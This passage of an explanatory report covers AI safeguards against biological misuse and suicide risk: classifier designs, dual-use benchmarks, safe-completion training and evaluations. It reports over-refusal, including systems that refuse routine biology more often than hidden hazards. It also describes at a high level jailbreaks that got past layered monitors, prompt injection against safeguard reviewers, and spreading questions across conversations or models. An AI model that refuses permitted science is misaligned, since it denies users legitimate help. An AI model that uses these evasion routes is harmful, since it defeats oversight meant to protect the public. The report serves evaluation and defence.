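Tests of GPT-5.5 had a similar result. OpenAI reports that persistent expert testers could get the chat model itself to fail, but that the reasoning classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. The final system blocked all the serious biological jailbreaks that testers found and OpenAI verified, but this doesn't show whether it would block those the testers didn't find.

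The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also got past the combined layers in early versions of the ChatGPT agent. It found seven universal attacks, meaning techniques that work across many prohibited requests. OpenAI had let the institute read the monitor's reasoning and the text of the policy, which an ordinary attacker would not be able to see. OpenAI patched all seven attacks. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the agent and found three weaknesses that let it get past some layers but not all. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI also warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could make the monitoring a single point of failure.

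A reasoning model used as a reviewer can be vulnerable to instructions in the text it reviews. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard ignore higher-priority instructions. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the general-purpose models they were built from. OpenAI says it needs more research to understand why the safeguard models tend to do worse on tests of this kind. It ran these tests in a chat setting, for which the models are not intended, and gives no such figures for Safety Reasoner. Even with these limits, the results give no reason to assume that training a model to apply policies makes it harder to manipulate.

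SecureBio has also measured both kinds of error in the complete system with its BioTIER benchmark, which contains requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse and others that it considers benign. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests in the first group, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the previous generation. Astra also wrongly refused 4.7% of the benign requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

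Some of the remaining 17% may not be dangerous leaks. SecureBio's list may not match OpenAI's policy, and the group noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the replies counted in such figures vary considerably in risk.

### Anthropic's route from a written rule to a classifier

Anthropic also begins with a written policy, but uses it earlier in the process. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a "constitution" that lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model uses the constitution to write many synthetic examples, and Anthropic then trains two classifiers on them, one for users' prompts and another for Claude's replies.

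Generating training examples with a model is faster than collecting real ones. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples, though it still has to retrain the classifiers. The approach depends on how closely the generated examples resemble what attackers and ordinary scientists write. If the harmless examples are too obviously harmless, the classifier may learn to flag a lot of legitimate biology.

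In an automated test, 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. On a sample of real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That is about 19% of the new total, in the same range as OpenAI's 16%, although the two companies may be counting different things.

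Anthropic's successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), looks more like OpenAI's design. Lightweight classifiers, some of which use Claude's internal activations, screen all the traffic. They send only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation and evaluates each reply in the context of the conversation. Anthropic reported that the system used a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange, and that it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

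Anthropic's first stage looks for suspicious content, while OpenAI's looks for a topic. Filtering for suspicion saves money because far less text is passed on, but it requires a small model to make a harder judgement. A student's question about vaccines would go to OpenAI's reasoning model but would probably never reach Anthropic's larger classifier. That classifier has learned the rules from examples, whereas OpenAI's reasoning model is given the rules each time. The companies' published figures come from different tests, so they don't show which design works better.

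### The missing self-harm figures

These results all concern weapons, except for OpenAI's general tests, which cover moderation as a whole. OpenAI does not appear to have published recall or precision for its internal self-harm filter or for Safety Reasoner's decisions about self-harm. It has published scores for the chat model's own behaviour. For example, in difficult conversations modelled on real use, the ChatGPT agent's replies avoided unsafe content in 90.8% of cases involving self-harm intent and 94.7% of those involving self-harm instructions. Those scores do not show how many of the remaining replies a filter would have caught.

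OpenAI's publication rules probably explain the gap better than the difficulty of the measurement does. The biology figures appear in system cards because of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI says the framework requires highly capable models to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise those risks, and that the cards summarise the evidence. The framework's categories include biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, but not self-harm.

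The biology results are a poor guide to how well the two-stage design works on other subjects. In the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI used the same design for both subjects and measured an overall recall of 94.8% for biology but only 80.6% for cybersecurity.

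## Dual use: telling dangerous biology from ordinary biology

A lot of work in biology is dual-use. People who develop vaccines grow viruses, alter them and study how the immune system reacts, and someone making a weapon might need some of the same skills. An AI company can easily decide to refuse a request for help with an attack, or to answer a question about how cells divide. The difficult requests are those that a scientist and an attacker might both make, sometimes in the same words.

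The topic filter can ignore this difficulty, but the reasoning monitor has to decide whether a particular reply would help the attacker.

### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI based its taxonomy of biological threats on a study of how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus, which it checked with outside experts. The study gave most weight to steps that an attacker can't skip, that many kinds of attacker would have to take, and that AI would greatly help with. The company also uses the resulting categories to train the chat model.

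| Category | What belongs in it | What an ordinary user should get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real weapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the safety checks on DNA orders | A refusal |
| High-risk dual use | Meaningful help to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a biological agent that replicates itself | No detailed, actionable help |
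| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable someone to do experiments or computational research, or to acquire materials | A general answer |

Dual use is high-risk when the reply gives meaningful, actionable help and low-risk when it doesn't, so two replies about the same virus can belong to different categories. A good purpose doesn't change the category. OpenAI says that high-risk dual use can include work on vaccines and medicines.

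The published definitions are short, and reading them literally gives some odd results. Help with growing "a self-replicating biological agent" might include help with harmless laboratory bacteria, but toxins are excluded because they don't replicate. The full policy, which OpenAI keeps private, is presumably more precise.

### Some hard cases

Suppose a student asks how a respiratory virus spreads. Explaining the role of droplets, close contact and ventilation is low-risk, and so is saying that some variants spread more easily than others. If the student then asks how to make this virus spread more easily, a specific answer would be dangerous even if the student is only curious.

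A question from a researcher whose virus cultures keep failing is harder to handle. It is probably legitimate, but the most useful reply would be detailed troubleshooting, which could also help an attacker who had followed published instructions and got stuck. An ordinary user should therefore get only general advice, such as what kinds of control experiment to run. That will frustrate a real virologist, who would need trusted access to get more detailed help.

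A policy analyst's question about past weapons programmes sounds more alarming but is usually easier to answer safely. Describing which governments ran programmes and which treaties banned them doesn't help anyone do laboratory work. The reply becomes dangerous if it explains how a programme solved a technical problem.

None of these people has to say what the information is for, and an attacker who gave a reason would presumably lie.

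Sometimes the wording of a request suggests the opposite of its actual risk. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests to an AI agent. One asks for molecules that bind to a named toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The other asks for a standard way to produce a protein and supplies its sequence in an attached file. That protein is a toxin, although nothing in the text of the request is alarming.

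### How well current systems tell them apart

That pair comes from a set of 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published research, and 46 are fictional scenarios with a hazard hidden in the attached data. Wintermute and colleagues ran them on 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

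A system that refused tasks at random would have refused both groups at about the same rate, so by this measure most of the systems did worse than chance. But the test is deliberately hard. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the specialists wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning signs. The routine tasks also carry some risk, so a cautious company might reasonably refuse some of them.

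Systems that refused many routine tasks also tended to refuse many hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates. The researchers take this as evidence that refusals depend on surface wording. Most refusals came from the companies' outer filters, before the agent could reason about the task. For example, GPT-5.5's outer filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%.

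An agent that opens the files can in principle detect what the filter can't. When the researchers asked agents to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. But some of that gain may reflect general suspicion, because in one configuration GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of routine tasks. The outer filters also blocked so many requests that few runs tested the agents' judgement.

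In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) controlled for the task by writing each protein-design request in three versions with different targets. One target was a human protein with no known security concern. Another came from an organism that needs a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization considers a priority pathogen. The third was a toxin or came from one of the most dangerous or tightly regulated agents. In May 2026, they tested 19 models on 47 of these triples.

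A high refusal rate was a poor sign that a model could tell dangerous targets from ordinary ones. Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of requests about the most dangerous group, but also 92% of those about ordinary human proteins. Grok 4.20 separated the targets far better, refusing 82% and 3% respectively, and it refused about half as many requests overall.

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of requests about the most dangerous targets, but 96% of a separate set of explicit requests for help making something more harmful. It could detect plainly malicious requests but treated most of the dual-use ones as at least partly acceptable.

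That isn't necessarily a failure, because the dual-use requests had a legitimate research context and a molecule that binds to a toxin could be a medicine. *RefusalBench* also sorts requests by target, while OpenAI's categories depend on how much the reply helps. A model that followed OpenAI's policy might answer many of these requests in general terms and score badly on *RefusalBench*.

Weidener and colleagues doubt that keywords explain every refusal. Even when the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 84% of requests to design enzymes but only 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure. A filter based only on dangerous names would not produce that difference. Refusals may instead depend on how directly someone could use the answer, although the researchers didn't test this by changing individual words.

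SecureBio's benchmark, which OpenAI used to test Astra, is closer to OpenAI's taxonomy. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes its 542 prompts, which 15 specialists wrote and checked in three rounds. Of these, 249 cover a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 cover dual-use research that the authors would make available to verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, though many concern virology, biosafety or bioweapons.

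Across 52 models, refusal rates for dangerous and dual-use prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The models that refused dangerous and dual-use prompts most reliably also refused harmless prompts most often, and the harmless prompts refused by the two strictest models were mainly ones close to the boundary. Models therefore seem fairly good at recognising obviously harmless biology, but much less consistent about everything closer to the boundary.

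Some misses, however, don't look like borderline cases. On one of the catastrophic topics, which SecureBio has kept secret, most of the 52 models answered every question. Since so many companies share this gap, they may have overlooked the topic when writing their policies and training examples.

A company can also improve its safeguards without blocking much more harmless science. When SecureBio retested Gemini 3.1 Pro within weeks, the model refused 73.5% of dangerous and dual-use prompts, up from 45.5%, with almost no change on the harmless ones. Google appears to have added an outer filter, since nearly all the refusals now came from one. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, so published scores can go out of date quickly.

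### Harmless answers that add up

*BioTIER* and *RefusalBench* test one question at a time, but a user can spread a project over many conversations. Each reply might be general enough for the monitor to correctly classify it as low-risk, while the replies together give more help than the policy allows in a single answer. A user can also ask for slightly more detail each time, so that no single step looks large.

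OpenAI listed both possibilities among the remaining risks of its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It considered the risk low because of an experiment with contractors who had studied science or engineering but not biology. They took two one-hour quizzes, one about producing a dangerous toxin and the other about producing a dangerous bacterium. They had search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and for one they could also use ChatGPT agent with its safeguards in place.

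On the toxin quiz, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the bacterium quiz, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, and the results are evidence against one, but the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

It is also weak evidence about answers that add up over time. In OpenAI's threat model, an attacker questions the model for weeks or months, while the participants had an hour per quiz after at least a day to get used to the agent.

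Two SecureBio virologists who tested the same agent for about 10 hours were more worried. They found that it could handle background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in a single interaction, and that its accurate citations made obscure publications easier to reach. The agent can therefore combine some of the pieces in one reply, which should be easier to catch than a project spread over months because the monitor receives the combined text.

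When questions are spread across separate conversations, a company has to look at the account's history. Even a complete history would not include what the user learned from another company's model. SecureBio found that the most permissive model it tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts by itself. An attacker could use a model like that for most questions and a more capable one for a few general questions that look innocent.

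### Safe completions

If intent is easy to hide and the danger depends on detail, it makes sense to judge the reply instead of the person's intent. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025 and calls it safe completion. The model gives as much help as the policy allows, which for a dual-use question often means a general answer.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the problem with the older method of training models either to comply fully or to refuse. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, so an attacker could have got the details just by rephrasing the question.

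Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant policy, and records its reasoning and answer. OpenAI then filters out unsafe answers and trains the new model on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt, so the new model learns to apply the rules from memory. The examples teach it to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out restricted details, and a polite refusal that offers an alternative.

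In the second stage, reinforcement learning, one grading model scores how well each reply follows the safety policy, and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety. A reply can earn a high helpfulness score indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal well or suggesting a safe alternative.

For the researcher with the failing virus cultures, a complete troubleshooting guide might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0 (all scores here are invented). A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation of why cultures fail might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to prefer the general explanation.

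Multiplying the scores can still favour some violations. A borderline reply with a safety score of 0.7 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 would score 0.63, slightly more than the fully compliant explanation. How often training rewards such replies depends on how sharply the safety score drops near the boundary.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to suit the new method. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking something like advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the reply would meaningfully facilitate harm, which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting can do this, while a broad overview usually doesn't. For example, the model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms.

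Intent still matters if the user reveals it. Someone who says they want to blow up a building should get a refusal, even to a question the model would normally answer. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so two people may get different answers to the same question.

### What the tests found

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in the safety method, and compared them. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. This second comparison is more realistic but less controlled, because the two models differ in many other ways.

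The controlled comparison, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, showed better safety on dual-use prompts and similar safety on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also credits safe completions with making GPT-5's faster version significantly safer than GPT-4o on illicit requests.

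Automated graders produced those scores, so OpenAI also hired people to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement.

| Models compared | Replies rated safe: refusal training | Replies rated safe: safe completions | Refusal-trained model more helpful | Safe-completion model more helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
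| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The reviewers had a strong record on knowledge work in general, but the paper doesn't say that they were biologists. They may have been better at judging whether a reply was useful than whether a laboratory detail was dangerous.

For biology, Yuan and colleagues used a separate set of 620 prompts. A full answer to most of them could help someone cause harm, and the rest only looked dangerous. In the controlled comparison, the two methods were equally safe, but safe completions scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness. GPT-5 scored higher than o3 on both safety and helpfulness.

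GPT-5's unsafe biology replies were also less severe. Graders judged 14.7% of them to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But only the controlled comparison isolates the training method, which in that test made biology answers more useful without measurably changing how often they were safe. GPT-5's better safety rate on these prompts may be due more to its other improvements.

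### What judging the reply leaves open

Safe completion removes the need to guess a user's motives, but the company still has to decide how much detail is too much. OpenAI acknowledges that experts don't fully agree on where that limit should be for dual-use work, and that it prefers to err on the side of caution. Even a model that follows the resulting policy perfectly can withhold too much or too little.

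A partial answer is also harder to grade than a refusal. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the requests about the most dangerous targets but gave partial help on at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of partial answers was 64%. Such an answer might be a good safe completion or a usable procedure with a warning attached, and counting refusals doesn't show which.

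The benchmarks also count these answers differently. *BioTIER* counts a reply as a refusal if it gives only generic information in place of what the user asked for, while *RefusalBench* could count a similar reply as partial compliance. A model that switched from refusals to safe completions might therefore look unchanged on *BioTIER* and more permissive on *RefusalBench*. Neither benchmark measures how much an attacker could do with the answer.

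*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts. These figures would at least show whether a system distinguishes dangerous biology from harmless biology or blocks the whole subject.

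Companies can also improve refusals without giving partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but steers the model towards explaining its refusals and offering constructive alternatives. This avoids some of the ambiguity of partial help, although the company still has to decide correctly which requests to refuse.

The hidden toxin is a problem for either approach. Many legitimate projects use a standard procedure for producing a protein, and the reply may look the same whether the protein is a harmless enzyme or a poison. A monitor that reads only the reply would have no basis for blocking it. To catch the toxin, some part of the system has to examine the attached file and determine what the protein does.

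## Suicide risk: telling danger from ordinary talk of death and distress

To judge suicide risk, a system has to infer what a person feels or intends to do from text, which is only partial evidence of either. Detecting a hidden toxin is easier in this respect, because the system can examine the file itself. People in no danger often mention death because they are grieving, joking, writing novels or complaining about work, and some people in great danger hardly mention it.

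The reviewing model and the chat model have to judge how serious a remark is and whether it is about the user at all.

### From a wish to be dead to a plan

In everyday speech, "being suicidal" can mean several different things. Clinicians distinguish between them, often using the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Posner and colleagues published in 2011. An interviewer asks about five levels of suicidal thought, from least to most severe. The messages in the table are invented.

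| Level | What the person reports | How it might sound in a chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A wish to be dead or not to wake up | "I wish I could fall asleep and stay asleep." |
| 2 | Thoughts of ending their life, with no method in mind | "I've been thinking about killing myself." |
| 3 | Thoughts of a method, without intent to act | "I've thought about how, but I never would." |
| 4 | Some intent to act, without a detailed plan | "Some nights I really mean to do it." |
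| 5 | A specific plan and the intent to carry it out | "I've picked the day and I'm going through with it." |

Clinicians often call the wish to be dead passive ideation, and the other four levels active ideation. A plan covers how, when and where, while intent is the will to act. A person can have either without the other. Someone may have thought about a method for years without meaning to use it, while someone else may mean to die tonight without having worked out how. A classifier that reacted mainly to mentions of methods would wrongly rank the first person as being in more danger.

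Interviewers record suicidal behaviour separately from suicidal thoughts. Suicidal behaviour includes attempts, attempts that the person or somebody else stopped, and preparations such as writing a note. An act counts as suicidal only if the person had at least some wish to die, so the scale puts non-suicidal self-injury in its own category. Such self-injury is still a warning sign, because people who injure themselves are more likely than others to attempt suicide later.

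Systems may also overlook self-injury more easily than suicidal thoughts. In their audit of the Ash app, Stamatis and colleagues found three cases in which neither the chatbot nor the classifier gave the user crisis resources. All three involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts, although three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

The companies' published categories are coarser than the clinical ones. OpenAI's weekly count of users is based on planning or intent, which corresponds roughly to the top two clinical levels, so it might leave out a user who only ever wished not to wake up.

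An interviewer can ask a follow-up question when a remark is ambiguous, but a classifier has to score what the person has already written. The chat model can also ask, and if a user writes "I don't think I can do this any more", a direct question about suicidal thoughts would probably clarify more than further analysis of the sentence. Experts at Anthropic noted as an improvement that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly about suicidal thoughts. It was also more likely to distinguish such thoughts from urges to self-injure.

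### Talk of death with other meanings

Idioms are the easiest case. A language model has seen "this commute is killing me" so often that it should rarely misread it.

Grief is harder to assess. A widow who writes "I keep wishing I'd gone with him" may be describing ordinary mourning, but her words also fit the lowest level of the Columbia scale. She may need sympathy, a gentle question, or both. If the service sends her only a crisis number, she may feel unheard.

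Fiction is difficult because the same text can serve a story or a real plan. Testers for *Claude*, a review by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families, asked for a suicide note for a fictional story and received a realistic one. The text of such a note doesn't show whether it is meant for a character or for the user. Still, novels have long dealt with suicide, and a writer can usually get help with a character's despair without a usable note or a method.

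A nurse or a student may ask which age groups have the highest suicide rates, and a factual answer is safe for almost anyone. An answer about which methods are most often fatal could help someone choose one, whatever the reason for asking. The service can decide how to respond based on what the reply would enable, as in OpenAI's approach to dual-use biology.

In some conversations, the person at risk is someone the user knows. A user who writes "My flatmate says everyone would be better off without her. What do I say?" needs advice on how to talk to the flatmate and where the two of them can get help. A classifier trained mostly on first-person statements might miss this message, and a system that detects only the suicidal content might respond as if the user were the one at risk. Some people who ask about a friend are actually asking about themselves.

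So classifying a message as grief, fiction or research doesn't show that the user is safe. Anthropic's single-message tests used messages that clearly indicated risk, benign messages, and messages with unclear intent, which included fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. Claude Opus 4.5's 98.6% score in December 2025 was for the messages that clearly indicated risk. The model refused 0.075% of the benign messages, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic gave no score for the unclear messages, which are the hardest to judge.

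### The same sentence in two conversations

Earlier messages often decide what a later one means. In these invented examples, the final message is identical each time.

| Final message | An earlier message that makes it harmless | An earlier message that makes it worrying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "My sister is taking the cat for good." | "I got the job in Oslo, but the flat doesn't allow pets." | "I've been giving my things away. Nobody needs me here." |
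| "I won't be a problem after Friday." | "I've handed in my notice, so my manager can relax." | "My family would be happier without me." |
| "I want to die." | "I just called my teacher Mum in front of the whole class." | "I haven't slept since the funeral and I can't see the point." |

If a worrying conversation and a harmless one end with the same message, a classifier that sees only that message must give it the same score in both. A threshold low enough to flag the worrying conversation will also flag the harmless one. More training on single messages cannot fix this, because the information that distinguishes the two conversations is in the earlier messages.

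Reading the whole conversation helps, but it doesn't settle how long a warning sign should count. Someone who was desperate on Monday may want help with a tax form on Thursday. A model that ignored what the user said on Monday could miss a sign of danger in a later question, but treating every later question as a possible part of a suicide plan would make the model exhausting to use, and the user might stop confiding in it.

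### Codes, languages and age

Some people avoid explicit words for suicide and self-harm. Social media users began writing "unalive" instead of "kill" to get around moderation, and many now use it as a joke. The Ash user mentioned earlier taught the chatbot a private code for self-harm, which the app's classifier then failed to recognise. Developers can add a popular euphemism to the training data, but they can't anticipate a code that one person invents during a conversation, and a model could interpret that code only if its input included the user's explanation.

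Ash's developers trained their classifier on real user messages, hoping to cover more of the ways people express risk. Stamatis and colleagues argue that test prompts written by researchers may lack the linguistic and cultural variety of real use. This probably applies to researchers' training examples as well.

Idioms also differ between languages. Korean speakers often say they are so hungry or bored they will die, which sounds alarming when translated literally. A model trained mostly on English could wrongly flag such phrases and miss a Korean euphemism for suicide.

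Anthropic runs its single-message tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Across all seven, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of self-harm messages that posed a potential risk. That average could include a weaker result in one language. If each language had the same number of messages, six scores of 100% and one of 95% would also average 99.3%. The tests also leave out most of the world's languages, including many for which models have much less training text.

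Teenagers add another difficulty, because they may exaggerate more, use newer slang and have fewer people to turn to. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to apply age-specific limits on self-harm and several other subjects when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. In OpenAI's tests, built from difficult real examples, Astra followed the company's standards for teenagers better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including self-harm.

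Those limits depend on judging the user's age correctly. Claude.ai is for adults, but Common Sense Media tested it with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Claude often asked about age before discussing a sensitive subject, and tended to assume that testers who dodged the question were teenagers. But it did not always check age in similar conversations, and its suspicions in one chat did not carry over to the next.

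### Detecting a warning sign is not predicting a death

A system that recognised every expression of suicidal intent could still not predict who would die by suicide. In the earlier calculation about rare cases, a true case meant a conversation that showed signs of risk. Clinicians can check for those signs by reading the conversation, but to check a prediction of death they would have to wait and see whether the person died.

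By the earlier estimate, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in one week, whereas the World Health Organization estimated that about 727,000 people died by suicide worldwide in all of 2021. Most of the users in that weekly count will not die by suicide, though many may be suffering badly and all may need help.

*Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies, spanning 50 years, that tried to predict suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths from what was known about a person. It measured prediction as the chance that a randomly chosen person who later had the outcome would rank as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The known risk factors scored a little below 0.6 for all three outcomes, and prediction had not improved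 over the 50 years.

Most of those studies looked at one risk factor at a time, and on average they followed people for nearly ten years. Statistical models that combine many factors do better, at least on the ranking measure. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 such models from studies of more than 14 million people, and most scored at least 0.8. Yet for most models, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so, again because the base rate is low.

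Kessler and colleagues (2020) replied to this kind of criticism in *Suicide Prediction Models*. They agreed that existing tools had little clinical value and might sometimes do harm, but objected to judging a tool by its precision alone, because whether acting on a flag does more good than harm depends on the action. A precision of 1% might justify a friendly phone call but could not justify locking someone in a ward. This is essentially Elkan's threshold rule applied to medicine. They also recommended screening in stages, much as OpenAI does with its conversations.

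Newer methods haven't solved the problem. *Machine Learning Algorithms and Their Predictive Accuracy for Suicide and Self-harm* (Spittal et al., 2025), a review, found that machine-learning models classed as low risk more than half of the people who later sought care for self-harm or died by suicide.

Expressed suicidal thoughts are also a weak guide to who will die by suicide. This limit matters more for a chatbot, because its classifier can react only to what people disclose. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Suicide* (McHugh et al., 2019) pooled studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. About 41% of those who died had expressed such thoughts. Among everyone who had expressed them, about 1.7% died by suicide over an average of about nine years. A perfect detector of suicidal talk would therefore have missed most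 of the deaths in these studies, and few of the people it flagged would have died by suicide.

These results may not fully apply to chatbots. The studies mostly recorded what people told a clinician or researcher, and some people may be franker with software. A conversation can also show what someone intends to do in the next hour, which an old medical record cannot. Chat logs may therefore predict short-term danger better than clinical records do, but testing this would require linking private conversations to later deaths, and the companies do not appear to have published any such study.

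For now, designing the system to respond well to distress is more defensible than designing it to predict deaths, because a person who says they want to die needs a good reply whether or not they would have acted.

### Single messages

Most published figures on suicide and self-harm measure how good the chat model's replies are, not how much a filter catches.

Stamatis and colleagues used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians in an earlier study had sorted into five levels of risk. They asked each question 100 times and recorded how often a model answered it directly.

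| Clinicians' risk rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 clearly distinguished very-low-risk questions from very-high-risk ones, though GPT-5.2 answered more than half of the high-risk questions, several of which concern methods. GPT-5.1's result for the very-high-risk group came almost entirely from one question. Ash avoided answering the dangerous questions, but also nearly all of those that clinicians considered very low risk, so its caution is weak evidence of whether it can tell them apart.

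A direct answer isn't always bad. The medium-risk group includes a person who reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, and most people would want the model to give some. Ash's developers may reasonably want a mental health chatbot to ask why someone is interested in statistics before giving them.

Models now score so high on Anthropic's own single-message tests that the results hardly distinguish one model from another. Without product instructions, five models from 2026 scored between 98.8% and 99.7%. With the standing instructions that Claude.ai adds to every conversation, Fable 5.1 scored 100%, but its refusals of benign messages about suicide and self-harm rose from zero to 0.45%.

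### Longer conversations

The longer tests give the tested model far more chances to fail, because a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. Policy experts at Anthropic describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user.

| Model | Appropriate, model alone | Appropriate, on Claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
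| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

Some of the gap between 99% on single messages and 60% here comes from the scoring. A model with an independent 95% chance of replying well each time would get through ten replies without a lapse only about 60% of the time. Real lapses are probably not independent, but the risk to a user still accumulates over a long conversation.

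A conversation can also fail without including instructions for self-harm. Reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or agreed too readily with a user's fears about seeking help. It still discouraged self-harm and pointed the user towards other people. Anthropic changed the Claude.ai instructions before launch to reduce both problems.

Those instructions raised Fable 5.1's score by 34 percentage points, which suggests that the underlying model can respond well but doesn't do so reliably without them. A companion app built on the same model without such instructions may perform much closer to the lower score. Anthropic had used the same remedy when Fable 5 handled some suicide and self-harm conversations worse than earlier models.

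The newer scores do not establish that Claude has deteriorated since December 2025, when Anthropic reported 86% for Opus 4.5, also without product instructions. The company has since updated its tests, and the newer comparison does not include Opus 4.5. The margins of error are also wide. If they are 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points is about what 50 conversations would produce, so the differences between the newer models may be due to chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5, so there is no sign of a large recent change.

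Anthropic also tested whether models could recover after a conversation had started badly. It had newer models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared as feedback, some of which older models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and the older Opus 4.1 in 36%. The test is hard because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

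OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an automated grader had tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It judged the model's replies compliant with company policy 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The company also estimated that replies that did not fully comply fell by 65% in real traffic, but it could measure this only in conversations it had detected.

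The company also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations that it selected because models were likely to fail in them. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 86%, because the long conversations included requests for self-harm instructions. Repeatedly refusing an explicit request may be easier for a model than detecting that a quiet user is getting worse.

OpenAI tested that second ability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It used conversations in which the model usually has to infer from the whole exchange, rather than any single message, that the user may intend self-harm or violence. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on every set of these conversations. It tested the model both alone and with a safeguard that brings in warning signs from other conversations.

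### Warning signs from an earlier chat

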